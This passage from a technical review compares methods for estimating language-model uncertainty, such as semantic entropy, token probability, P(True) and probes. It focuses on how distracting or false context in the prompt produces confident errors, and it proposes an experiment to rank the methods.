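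This may explain some of the growth on LCA and DialFact. The noisy sets still contained the correct answer about 90% of the time despite the large loss of accuracy, which suggests that Nguyen and colleagues fitted new thresholds for the noisy prompts. A deployed system would not get that correction without new questions with known answers. The averages also don't show whether the sets were larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

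It is also unclear why accuracy on both tasks fell back almost exactly to its level without documents. The model may have failed to pick out the relevant text, or the random documents may have pushed that text out of the prompt. The paper describes a 4,000-token limit on the documents in one of the eight methods, and LCA's documents average about 259,000 characters. If the relevant text was missing, the rise in uncertainty reflects the loss of useful information more than the effect of a distractor.

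### A cue that favors one wrong option

Another experiment in *URAG* more closely resembles giving the model a false passage. Nguyen and colleagues showed the model its own earlier confidence in each option, then repeated the test after swapping the highest confidence value with a lower one. When the model's first choice was right, the swapped values usually favored a wrong option.

With the simplest retrieval method, the swap lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets. On four of those six, the sets also became smaller, so the model appeared more certain even though it was less accurate. On CRAG, a collection of factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.61 while the average set shrank from 2.91 options to 2.46.

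The effect on certainty was clearer when the model had no documents. On DialFact, accuracy barely changed (0.46 to 0.44), but the average set shrank from 2.59 options to 2.02, and the share of sets containing the correct answer fell from 88% to 73%.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude instead that misleading confidence values increase uncertainty. However, they compare these results with a prompt that contains no confidence values, for which the average set size on CRAG was 2.29. The prompt with accurate values is a better control because it differs from the misleading prompt only in which options the values favor. As expected, random documents made the model less certain than it was with useful documents alone, while a cue for a particular wrong option often made it more certain than accurate values did.

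### How uncertainty should respond to a passage

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, proposed five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a passage is added to the prompt. They tested seven measures, including semantic entropy, on Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B, with ten samples per question at temperature 1. The table shows the axioms and the results for Llama 2 on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

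| Answer after adding the passage | What the passage does | Expected uncertainty | Result on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Supports the answer | Falls | Fell |
| Unchanged | Contradicts the answer | Rises | Fell |
| Changed | Contradicts the old answer, supports the new one | Falls | Fell |
| Changed | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Rises | Fell |
| Unchanged | Is unrelated to the question | Stays about the same | Rose slightly for most measures |

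In the main test, Soudani and colleagues assumed that the passages were true and treated every wrong answer as contradicting them, without comparing the answers with the passages. The fourth row therefore covers all questions on which a correct answer became wrong after retrieval, whatever the passages contained. This makes it especially relevant to distractors. A second version, which used a classifier to compare answers with passages, gave similar results.

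On these questions, semantic entropy fell from 4.19 to 3.41 with one standard retriever. (These values use the 2023 formula, which counts each meaning once.) The sum of eigenvalues, which roughly estimates how many different meanings the samples contain, also fell, from 2.56 to 1.41, so the answers had become more alike. Semantic entropy should have risen because the answers had become wrong, but it rose on only 29% of such questions in PopQA, 36% in Natural Questions and 55% in TriviaQA.

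Entropy was still of some use for comparing answers given with passages. Answers that had become wrong had an average entropy of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for those that stayed right and 3.01 for those that had become right. The AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.64 and 0.73 on the three question sets. A threshold set on questions without passages would be much less useful, because the new errors looked more certain than correct answers given without passages. Those correct answers had an average entropy between 3.8 and 4.2, both where retrieval left them correct and where it made them wrong.

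The results for irrelevant documents are harder to reconcile with the idea that such documents scatter answers. On PopQA as a whole, adding an irrelevant document lowered Llama 2's average semantic entropy from 4.86 to 4.37, and Mistral's from 5.66 to 3.73. Mistral's sum of eigenvalues fell from 4.18 to 1.08, so nearly all of its samples must have had the same meaning. The sum was also 1.08 with a relevant document.

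For Llama 2, semantic entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32 on the questions where the irrelevant document left the answer unchanged. Since the average over all questions fell, entropy must have fallen on the questions where the answer changed. That drop makes distractor errors hard to detect, although many of those questions probably had a wrong answer before the document was added.

Mistral may have replied each time that the document did not contain the answer. Such replies agree with each other, and exact-match grading against the reference answer would count them as wrong. If so, high agreement would indicate a consistent refusal, which is much less harmful than a consistent false answer. Soudani and colleagues do not separate refusals from false answers. Llama-3.2-3B, the smaller model in *URAG*, shows a milder version of the effect without this complication, because it chose from fixed options.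 When healthcare documents replaced the evidence for DialFact, its accuracy fell from 0.27 without documents to 0.24, and its average set shrank from 2.73 options to 2.62.

### Whether following the passage is an error

A user who supplies a passage often wants the model to follow it. For example, a company may want answers from its current policy documents even where they conflict with what the model learned in training. The prompts in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* and *URAG* tell the model to answer only with facts from the sources and to use only the provided context, respectively. A model that confidently repeats a false passage has followed these instructions. One could reasonably object that the experimenters caused the error and then counted the model's confidence in it as a failure.

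Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, distinguish two ways a claim can be correct. It is faithful if the retrieved passages entail it, and factual if established knowledge supports it. Repeating "Oliver Trump won the election" from a retrieved passage is faithful but not factual. An answer from the model's own memory can be factual even if no retrieved passage entails it.

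The objection succeeds if the task is to report what the passage contains. The passage is then not a distractor, and high agreement on its answer is appropriate. But Zhou and colleagues graded the answers against the facts, and people who ask such a system a question usually want the facts too and may never see the passage. For them, the answer is wrong and the high agreement on it is misleading, even though the model followed its instructions.

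The objection does limit what the experiment shows about models, because the experiment cannot distinguish a model that accepts the passage as true from one that would reject the claim if the instructions allowed it. Running the same false passages with a prompt that lets the model contradict them would show how much of the effect comes from the instructions.

When the passage is irrelevant, factuality and faithfulness mostly stop conflicting, because the passage doesn't support the wrong answer either. If the instructions limit the model to the passage, the correct reply is that the passage contains no answer, so it is not a concentrated error when every sample gives that reply.

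### Uncertainty measures designed for retrieval

Two measures designed for RAG take the relation between answer and passage into account, but both can make a false passage more convincing. Soudani and colleagues multiply an existing uncertainty score by 1.20 − α, where

α = 0.05 × (similarity of the answers with and without the passage) + 0.05 × (support for the old answer) + 0.90 × (support for the new answer).

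Each term in brackets lies between 0 and 1. A fact-checking model estimates how well the passage supports each answer. On ordinary retrieved passages, this method raised the AUROC of Llama 2's semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

When the passage is false, the correction makes a wrong answer look more certain and a correct one less certain. If the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one that the passage fully supports, α is 0.90 and the uncertainty is multiplied by 0.30. If it keeps the correct answer despite the passage, α is 0.05 and the uncertainty is multiplied by 1.15. The axioms assume that the passage is true, so this case is outside their intended use, but a retrieval system cannot always guarantee that the passage is true.

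Fadeeva and colleagues address the assumption more directly with FRANQ, which estimates the probability that a claim is true as

P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful).

FRANQ uses a separate model to estimate whether a claim is faithful, meaning that the passages entail it. For short answers, it estimates the chance that the claim is true from semantic entropy if the claim is faithful and from the sum of eigenvalues if it is unfaithful. For claims in longer answers, it uses the claim's token probability, computed with the passages in the prompt if the claim is faithful and without them if it is unfaithful. It then adjusts these scores using training examples with known answers. Fadeeva and colleagues report that FRANQ detects factual errors in RAG answers better than existing methods.

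This design recognizes that a faithful claim can be false, but its estimate still depends on the score for faithful claims. Suppose a false passage entails the model's answer with probability 0.95, and the samples agree so strongly that the adjusted semantic entropy gives the answer a 0.90 chance of being true if it is faithful. Even if an unfaithful answer would have only a 0.10 chance, FRANQ's estimate is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. Training on examples with many false passages would lower the 0.90, but by the same amount for true and false answers with the same entropy. In longer answers, the token probability without the passages could show that the model would not otherwise have made the claim, but FRANQ gives that probability almost no weight when the passage supports the claim.

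## Token probability, stated confidence and agreement compared

On ordinary errors, sampling agreement usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probability or P(True). When every sample repeats the same wrong answer, agreement gives almost no warning, and P(True) tends to do best of the three, though not by much. These comparisons did not add distractors to the prompts, so the ranking may not hold for errors caused by distractors.

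### What each score measures

Researchers calculate token probability in several ways, which can give quite different values for the same answer. Suppose a model answers the kiwi problem directly with "Oliver has 185 kiwis", each word is one token, and the four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Their product, the probability of the whole sequence, is 0.49. Products shrink as answers get longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean, which is 0.83 here. Others use only the probability of "185", which is 0.9. The 0.6 for "Oliver" may just mean that the model could have started with "He", which has nothing to do with whether 185 is right.

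If the whole answer is a single token, its token probability is p(answer | q, d), the probability of that answer given the question q and the distractor d. Agreement among samples at temperature 1 estimates the same quantity. Reading the probability directly removes the sampling noise but not the bias from the distractor. If the remark about small kiwis has raised the probability of 185 to 0.90, both scores will be about 0.90.

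Token probability and agreement differ more when an answer has several wordings. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, the token probability of "Paris" is 0.5, but about 90% of samples have that meaning. Temperature also affects agreement. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.90 at T = 1 and two rivals have 0.05 each, the wrong answer appears in about 99% of samples at T = 0.5, so agreement makes it look even more reliable than token probability does.

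Written reasoning changes the relation between them. With r for the reasoning,

p(answer | q, d) = Σ p(r | q, d) × p(answer | q, d, r),

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. Agreement estimates the left side, because each sample has its own reasoning. The token probability of the final answer is p(answer | q, d, r) for one piece of reasoning. A model that has just written "44 + 58 + 83 =" will almost certainly continue with 185, however unlikely it was to subtract the five in the first place.

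Token probability can therefore miss scattered errors too. In the invented scattered case, the correct answer, 190, had a probability of 0.40 and four wrong answers had 0.15 each. Agreement would be about 0.4, a clear warning, but each of the five answers could have a token probability of 0.99 at the end of its own solution, because the distractor affects the reasoning that comes before the answer. Averaging over the reasoning tokens as well would recover some of this uncertainty, but would mix it with uncertainty about wording.

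P(True) is measured by asking the model a second question, about whether a proposed answer is correct. Tan and colleagues give the model the original question, the answer and the options "A. True" and "B. False", then take the probability of "A". *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* instead asks whether the answer is correct and divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Stated confidence needs no access to probabilities, because the model writes out a number or a phrase, either along with its answer or in a separate call.

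Both methods add a judgment that can differ from the one that produced the answer. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The candidate with the highest generation probability matched the one with the highest P(True) on only 592 questions. The second judgment could therefore catch errors that agreement misses, although a mismatch alone doesn't show which answer was right.

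However, the distractor usually remains in the prompt for the second judgment. A model that subtracted the five kiwis because the remark seemed relevant may accept 185 for the same reason.

Showing a claim to a model can also raise its confidence in the claim, which the paper calls suggestibility. In its example, a model that knows nothing about a person might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. To correct for this, the model is also asked about several alternative answers, and the original confidence is divided by the total for all the answers if that total exceeds 1. If a model gives 185 a confidence of 0.9 and 190 a confidence of 0.6, the corrected value for 185 is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. But if the remark leads the model to give 190 only 0.05, the total is 0.95 and the confidence in 185 stays at 0.9. The correction works against a general tendency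 to accept claims, but not against a distractor that favors one answer over the others.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of these scores on concentrated errors. They took each model's greedy answers to TriviaQA and to SciQ, a set of science questions, and sorted the wrong ones into two groups. An error was self-consistent if all 15 extra samples repeated it, and inconsistent otherwise. They then built a test set for each kind of error. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers, and each had as many right answers as wrong ones.

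Semantic entropy used ten samples at temperature 0.5. Token probability was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of their probabilities. The researchers also trained a probe, a small neural network, on the hidden state of the answer's last token. The table gives the AUROC on inconsistent errors, then on self-consistent errors. The last column averages eight tests: four models on both question sets.

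| Score | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ | Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88; 0.46 | 0.82; 0.48 | 0.88; 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82; 0.63 | 0.66; 0.46 | 0.75; 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.76; 0.63 | 0.76; 0.62 | 0.79; 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92; 0.79 | 0.89; 0.83 | 0.91; 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91; 0.73 | 0.86; 0.75 | 0.89; 0.75 |

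Semantic entropy beat token probability and P(True) at detecting inconsistent errors in all eight tests. On self-consistent errors, P(True) beat semantic entropy in seven tests and beat token probability in six. Token probability was sometimes no better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, its AUROC was 0.46, so a self-consistent error had a higher token probability than a right answer slightly more than half the time.

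Which score works best overall therefore depends on the mix of errors. If the right answers are comparable, the AUROC on a mixed test set is the average of the two AUROCs, weighted by the share of each kind of error. With the averages in the table, semantic entropy has the highest AUROC when fewer than about 32% of the errors are self-consistent, and P(True) has the highest above that share. Token probability has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy only above about 56%, and never a higher one than P(True).

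Larger models may be closer to that crossover. Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors for nine models from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama family (1 to 70 billion). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As a hypothetical example, if a small model makes 400 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 100 of each, the self-consistent share of errors rises from 20% to 50%. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current ones.

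Semantic entropy scored poorly partly because of how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. Suppose every wrong answer in a test set has an entropy of zero. Semantic entropy can then at best tie a wrong answer with a right one, and never rate it as less certain. If a share z of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is z/2, so it cannot exceed 0.5. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.46 when 92% of the right answers have zero entropy. The actual scores need not follow it exactly, because the ten samples used to compute a score can differ a little even when the 15 used for selection agreed. But the result is little evidence of how semantic entropy performs on errors with an agreement of 0.8 or 0.9, where some samples give a different answer.

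The selection also puts token probability at a disadvantage, because an answer rarely appears in all 15 samples unless the model gives it a high probability. It affects P(True) less directly, because P(True) is measured by asking the model a different question. Some of P(True)'s lead may therefore be due to which errors Tan and colleagues chose.

Their test also had no distractors and did not ask the models to state a confidence level. A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly because it learned something false in training, and P(True) might differ between such an answer and one that a distractor in the prompt suggested.

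The probes held up best, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Tan and colleagues improved them further by adding hidden states from a second model. But the probes' average AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.81 to 0.75 when the training examples came from the other question set.

### P(True) on common misconceptions

P(True) did worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold*, which reported the AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on this set, reports 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. In the paper's separate comparison of four models, AUROC was 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy, 0.44 to 0.64 for P(True) and 0.80 to 0.94 for probes.

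With the same prompt for every question set, P(True) from Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.95 on SciQ and about 0.93 on FEVER and CommonsenseQA, but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. The paper explains the low score by arguing that a model which believes a misconception will endorse it when asked to check it. P(True) was also close to guessing on TruthfulQA in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so its lead on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors does not carry over to every kind of confident error.

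A distractor might similarly affect the check by making the wrong answer look right both times. The comparison is only suggestive, because a misconception comes from training and persists across prompts, while a distractor affects only prompts that contain it.

The probes' high scores also need careful interpretation. The researchers trained and tested the probes on correct and incorrect answers from the data set, not on answers the model had generated itself. Semantic entropy requires the model's own samples, so the two methods' scores are not entirely comparable.

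The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of question. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. Training on several question sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but hardly helped the three older GPT-2 models.

### Raw logits when all samples agree

Ma and colleagues designed Semantic Energy for cases where all samples agree and semantic entropy is zero. It uses the overall level of the logits, which is lost when a model converts them into probabilities. They argue that this level contains information about how much relevant training the model has had.

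To compute the score, one samples several answers and groups them by meaning, as for semantic entropy. The energy of an answer is the negative of its tokens' average logit. The energy of a group is the sum of its answers' energies divided by the total number of samples, and a lower value means more confidence. If nine of ten answers are 185, one is 190, and the average logit is 30 in every answer, the group for 185 has an energy of −27 and the group for 190 has −3. If all ten are 185, the energy is −30. Ten identical answers to another question, with an average logit of 20, have an energy of −20, which indicates less confidence, although semantic entropy is zero in both of these cases.

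Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and a set of factual questions in Chinese. Across all questions, Semantic Energy had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy. On questions where all samples agreed, Semantic Energy's AUROC was 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy's stayed at 0.50.

This is an improvement, but it doesn't reliably filter out unanimous errors. A threshold loose enough to accept 95% of the correct unanimous answers also accepted 80% to 88% of the wrong ones.

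A further, theoretical weakness is that the training loss does not directly tie the level of the logits to what a model has learned, because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly equivalent to energy and behave like it only because initialization and regularization indirectly constrain them.

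A false passage could mislead Semantic Energy by raising the logits of the wrong answer, though Ma and colleagues did not test false passages. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the false claim about "Oliver Trump" raised the top logit, so an energy computed from that token alone would make the false answer look more certain than the correct answer given without the claim. Semantic Energy averages over whole answers, so only a test can show how often false passages mislead it.

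### How the prompt can change which score wins

Comparisons of token probability and stated confidence often disagree, partly because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They asked five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer questions from four question sets and to write the probability that each answer was correct. They then kept the answers, stated confidence and grading fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they computed each answer's token probability.

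Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 across the 20 combinations of model and question set. Token probability looked clearly worse, with an AUROC of 0.568, when the prompt contained just the question and the label "Answer:". Its AUROC rose to 0.757, better than stated confidence, when it was computed under the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and its probability.

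The winner changed in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in eight of them the statistical intervals supported a different winner under each prompt. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, also showed the shift.

Most of the effect came from the instruction to give a short answer. Adding that instruction without a request for confidence raised the AUROC to about 0.72, whereas moving the label "Answer:" into the model's reply changed it by only about 0.02. The instruction probably helps because a model given a bare question often begins with a full sentence, which makes a short answer improbable whether it is right or wrong. The average token probability was 0.149 under the bare question and 0.732 under the prompt that had produced the answers.

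These results matter for any test of distractors, because a distractor is also text that comes before the answer. If a researcher removes the distractor and shortens the instructions at the same time, the change in token probability could come from either. When a system uses token probability to decide whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang recommend computing the probability and setting the threshold under the prompt that produced the answer.

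Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate, and found that stated confidence was poor at distinguishing a right answer from a plausible wrong one to the same question. The right answer received higher confidence in 32% of pairs, the same confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%. Counting each tie as half, the right answer was rated higher 55% of the time. Models rated their own original wrong answers about as highly as the correct ones.

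The contrast between this 55% and the AUROC of 0.702 suggests that stated confidence depends more on how hard a question seems than on which answer the model is judging. This reading is tentative because the two figures come from different sets of answers. If it is right, a distractor that leads the model to a wrong answer without making the question seem harder would leave stated confidence high. The GERB results give some support to this, since the added passages barely changed the models' difficulty ratings.

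*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) uses "distractors" to mean the wrong options in a multiple-choice question rather than distracting context, so it doesn't help here. The models answered 4,326 factual questions, first without options and then with the correct answer and three wrong ones shown. With the options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.450 to 0.037.

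The added text in this experiment included the correct answer, which made the task much easier. Even a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The lower calibration error mostly reflects accuracy rising toward confidence that was already high, so it does not show that distractors in the prompt improve confidence estimates.

### The best score for math

For math problems with written reasoning, agreement is the best of the three scores when errors are spread across different answers. In Althoubi's tests on problems without distractors, the entropy of the final answers predicted correctness far better than the entropy of an answer's own tokens. With reasoning on, a higher log-probability was associated with a lower chance of being correct at the same level of agreement.

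Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, offer some indirect support. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that failed to solve it. On two sets of math problems, semantic entropy had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with difficulty, compared with about 0.25 for the average entropy of a solution's tokens. Among problems that the model being tested had solved, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.14. A problem that other models fail is not necessarily one that this model gets wrong, and the study added no distractors, so the results are better evidence of what the scores respond to than of which errors they catch.

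Stated confidence looks like a weak signal of correctness for reasoning models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each training problem from three models. The stated values clustered at a few high numbers, even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. With so few distinct values, the scores can't separate many right answers from wrong ones.

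Training Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence did not fully solve this. It lowered the model's calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. When the trained model moved from an easier set of math problems to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Training the model first on examples with a wide spread of confidence values improved both calibration and ranking, so the weakness is not inevitable.

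Agreement is preferable only when samples differ, as they often did on GSM-IC and on Gema and colleagues' counting questions. If a distractor leads nearly every solution to 185, agreement and token probability will both be high. P(True) could still be low if the model recognizes the needless subtraction when it checks the answer, but these studies provide no direct evidence of how often that happens.

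### The best score for question answering

For short answers without written reasoning, agreement and token probability largely measure the same thing. Agreement has the advantage of counting different wordings of an answer together, and in Tan and colleagues' tests semantic entropy did clearly better on errors that varied between samples. However, agreement requires more computation because it needs about ten extra answers, while token probability comes with the original answer and P(True) takes one short extra query.

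Token probability seems slightly better than stated confidence when it comes from the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang report averages of 0.757 for token probability and 0.702 for stated confidence, but the order varied between models and question sets, and they did not measure agreement.

P(True) is worth adding to agreement for detecting confident errors, but it is unreliable. It did modestly better than agreement on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors and was close to guessing on TruthfulQA. It will probably work poorly when a passage is false, because a model that checks the answer with the passage in context will find text that supports the answer. Stated confidence should have the same problem. These last two points are inferences, but they are reason enough not to treat a high value from any of the three scores as evidence that a retrieved passage is true.

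### An experiment that would settle the ranking

None of these studies measured agreement, token probability and a second judgment on the same answers both with and without a distractor. An experiment to do this could start with math problems and factual questions that a model usually gets right. Each would need four versions: the original, one with neutral text of the same length, one with an irrelevant remark that invites a particular mistake, and one with a false statement of the answer. The instructions should stay the same across versions, because Kim and Kang's results show how much changing them can alter token probability.

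The model would answer each version 50 times at temperature 1. The first 25 answers would determine which answer to judge (the most common one) and whether the errors are scattered or concentrated. The other 25 would be used to calculate agreement and semantic entropy. This split avoids using the same samples both to select the errors and to calculate the scores being tested on them. Researchers should also report results at several levels of concentration, not only for errors that every sample repeats.

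Token probability would be calculated from the solutions that end in the chosen answer, once for the final answer alone and once for the whole solution. P(True) and stated confidence would each come from a separate model call about that answer, made once with the distractor in the prompt and once without it.

With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.65 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 by a standard approximation. Confirming a lead of 0.10, such as P(True)'s average lead over token probability on self-consistent errors, would take roughly this many answers. Comparing the scores on the same answers would make the test more sensitive. Math and question answering need separate samples of this size, as do scattered and concentrated errors.

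For each score, the researchers should also set a threshold that accepts 90% of the right answers to the original questions, keep it fixed, and count how many distractor errors pass. AUROC alone would not show how a deployed system would perform. If agreement rejects most scattered errors but accepts concentrated ones, the count will show how much this matters in practice. If P(True) catches the concentrated errors only when the distractor is left out of the second prompt, the benefit comes from changing the context, and asking the model to check its answer is not enough.

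## Checking an answer by changing the context or the model

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly doesn't show how much the answer depends on that prompt. Testing this requires changing the prompt, for example by removing the distracting remark from the kiwi problem, or using a different model. Either change can catch errors that resampling misses, but rewording the prompt does little if the distractor is still there, and a second model may base its answer on the same false passage.

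### The uncertainty that resampling leaves out

Suppose one question can appear in several contexts, and each context c has a weight w(c), with the weights summing to one. Picking a context at random and then sampling an answer gives the overall distribution p̄(a) = Σ w(c) × p(a | c). For any answer and context,

−log p̄(a) = −log p(a | c) + log [p(a | c) / p̄(a)].

Averaging both sides over contexts and answers gives

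total entropy = average entropy within a context + mutual information.

Mutual information measures how much the context reveals about the answer. It is zero if every context gives the same answer distribution, and for two equally weighted contexts it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The table shows this calculation for the kiwi problem with and without the remark. To keep the number of answers to three, we assume that the model's occasional mistakes without the remark are also 185 and 195.

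| | Without the remark | With the remark | Both, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| 185 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 195 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Entropy | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

The entropies within the two contexts average 0.52 nats. The total entropy is 0.90 nats, so the mutual information is 0.39 nats, calculated from the unrounded values. Someone who samples only the prompt with the remark measures that prompt's entropy, which also happens to be 0.39 nats, and never sees that the answer would change without the remark.

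The mutual information is larger when the distractor causes a mistake the model would not otherwise make. If the mistakes without the remark are 146 and 218, as in the earlier version of the clean case, the total rises to 1.11 nats and the mutual information rises to 0.60 nats.

A high value shows that the answer depends on the context, but not which context to trust. It would be just as high if the remark were essential and leaving it out caused the error. Estimating the value also takes several answers per context, because with only one from each, all of the variation looks like an effect of the context.

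### Rephrasing the question

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, introduced an early method of this kind for language models. It changes the prompt slightly, collects one answer to each version, and measures how well those answers match the original one:

1. Create several versions of the prompt by paraphrasing it, adding meaningless tokens such as extra punctuation, or changing the general instructions. The sampling temperature can change too.
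2. Get one answer to the original prompt and one to each new version.
3. Average the similarity between the original answer and each of the others, giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original prompt.

In the paper's example, GPT-3 wrongly answers "No" with a likelihood of 92% when asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Its answers to four paraphrases of the question split evenly between "Yes" and "No", all with likelihoods of at least 83%. The confidence score falls to 0.50.

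Across five models and four question sets, SPUQ cut the expected calibration error by 50% on average. Some of this reduction came from higher temperatures rather than paraphrasing. The benefit leveled off at about five altered prompts.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested more directly whether new wordings help more than extra samples. They kept the number of answers fixed and split them among different numbers of paraphrases. They represented each answer as a vector, so that partly similar answers lie close together, and used the total variance of the vectors as the score. Like entropy, this variance splits into the average variance within each wording and the variance between wordings. The table gives AUROC for twelve answers per question.

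| Model and score | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, four wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, semantic entropy | 0.801 | 0.831 | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| GPT-3.5, variance | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.692 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 chat, variance | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.681 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 base, variance | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |

Paraphrasing helped the two chat models but barely helped the base model, which was not trained as an assistant. The chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive to wording. With two wordings and six answers to each, differences between wordings accounted for 38% of its variance on TriviaQA, compared with 34% for the base model. Cox and colleagues expect about 17% from sampling noise alone.

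These questions contained no distractors. A faithful paraphrase of the kiwi problem still mentions the five smaller kiwis, so it keeps the bias. Suppose the new wording lowers the probability of 185 from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises the probability of 190 from 0.05 to 0.10. The mutual information between wording and answer is only 0.005 nats, so the answer looks as reliable as before.

SPUQ's weights make this worse because they count a version less the more it changes the prompt. Suppose the original prompt and four paraphrases all produce 185, and a fifth version without the remark, the only informative one, produces 190. If the paraphrases each have a similarity of 0.9 to the original and the fifth version has 0.6, the confidence in 185 is 3.6/4.2, or 0.86, compared with 0.80 under equal weights.

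Even without a distractor, some errors persist through every rewording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separates confident errors that at least one paraphrase or change of settings corrects from those that no such change corrects. It calls the persistent errors confabulations, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. About ten paraphrases were enough to classify most errors the same way a pool of 30 would.

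For a typical correctable error, only 17% of the 30 paraphrases led Gemma to the right answer, and 13% led Llama to it. If five paraphrases behave like independent draws at those rates, at least one will produce the right answer 61% of the time for Gemma and 50% for Llama.

Asking more varied questions can help. In *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024) ask one model several different questions that require the same fact, then let copies of the model compare and revise their answers. The final score is the entropy of those answers, with less weight on copies that repeatedly changed theirs. On three question sets, AUROC was 3.8% to 7.5% higher than with methods based on agreement. But on 50 questions whose answers the model did not know, the copies still converged on a wrong answer 10% of the time. A distractor would also remain in the new questions unless their writer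 left it out, and a copy that had read it could pass its wrong answer to the others.

### Adding distractors on purpose

CaliDist, the method Jawad and Caragea built around deliberate distractors, tests whether an answer holds up when the prompt argues for another one. It works on tasks with a fixed list of labels. The model first chooses a label with confidence p₀. The method then adds a distractor for each label the model did not choose, and records the new label and its confidence pⱼ for each of the k altered prompts:

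μ = (1/k) × the sum of pⱼ over the prompts where the label changed

δ = |p₀ − the average of all pⱼ|

λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method rescales λ to run from 0 to 10 and multiplies p₀ by 1/(1 + e^(−β(λ − α))). It chooses α and β using 200 examples with known answers.

Suppose a model picks one of three labels with confidence 0.90. With one distractor, it switches to another label with confidence 0.80. With the other, it keeps its original label with confidence 0.90. Then μ is 0.40, δ is 0.05 and λ is about 12. If it had kept its original label both times, with the same confidences, λ would be about 20.

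The formula can make the least stable answer look the most reliable. If the model switches both times with confidence 0.90, μ is 0.90 but δ is zero, so λ becomes enormous. Exact ties like this are more likely with stated confidence, because models repeat the same few values. This may be one reason CaliDist did little to improve the calibration of stated confidence on proprietary models. GPT-4o-mini's average calibration error was 11.9% without CaliDist and 10.9% to 12.2% with it, depending on the distractor style.

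The results were much better with token probabilities. Average calibration error fell from 23% to 7% across seven benchmarks and six models. For a three-label task, the method needed three model calls, while the agreement methods used 15.

Part of this improvement comes from fitting the scores to labeled examples, which the agreement methods did not use. Temperature scaling is a fairer comparison because it also adjusts confidence using labeled examples. For Llama 3.1, the average error was 7.4% with temperature scaling and 4.1% to 4.5% with CaliDist. For Qwen3, it was 24.1% with temperature scaling and 3.8% to 5.2% with CaliDist.

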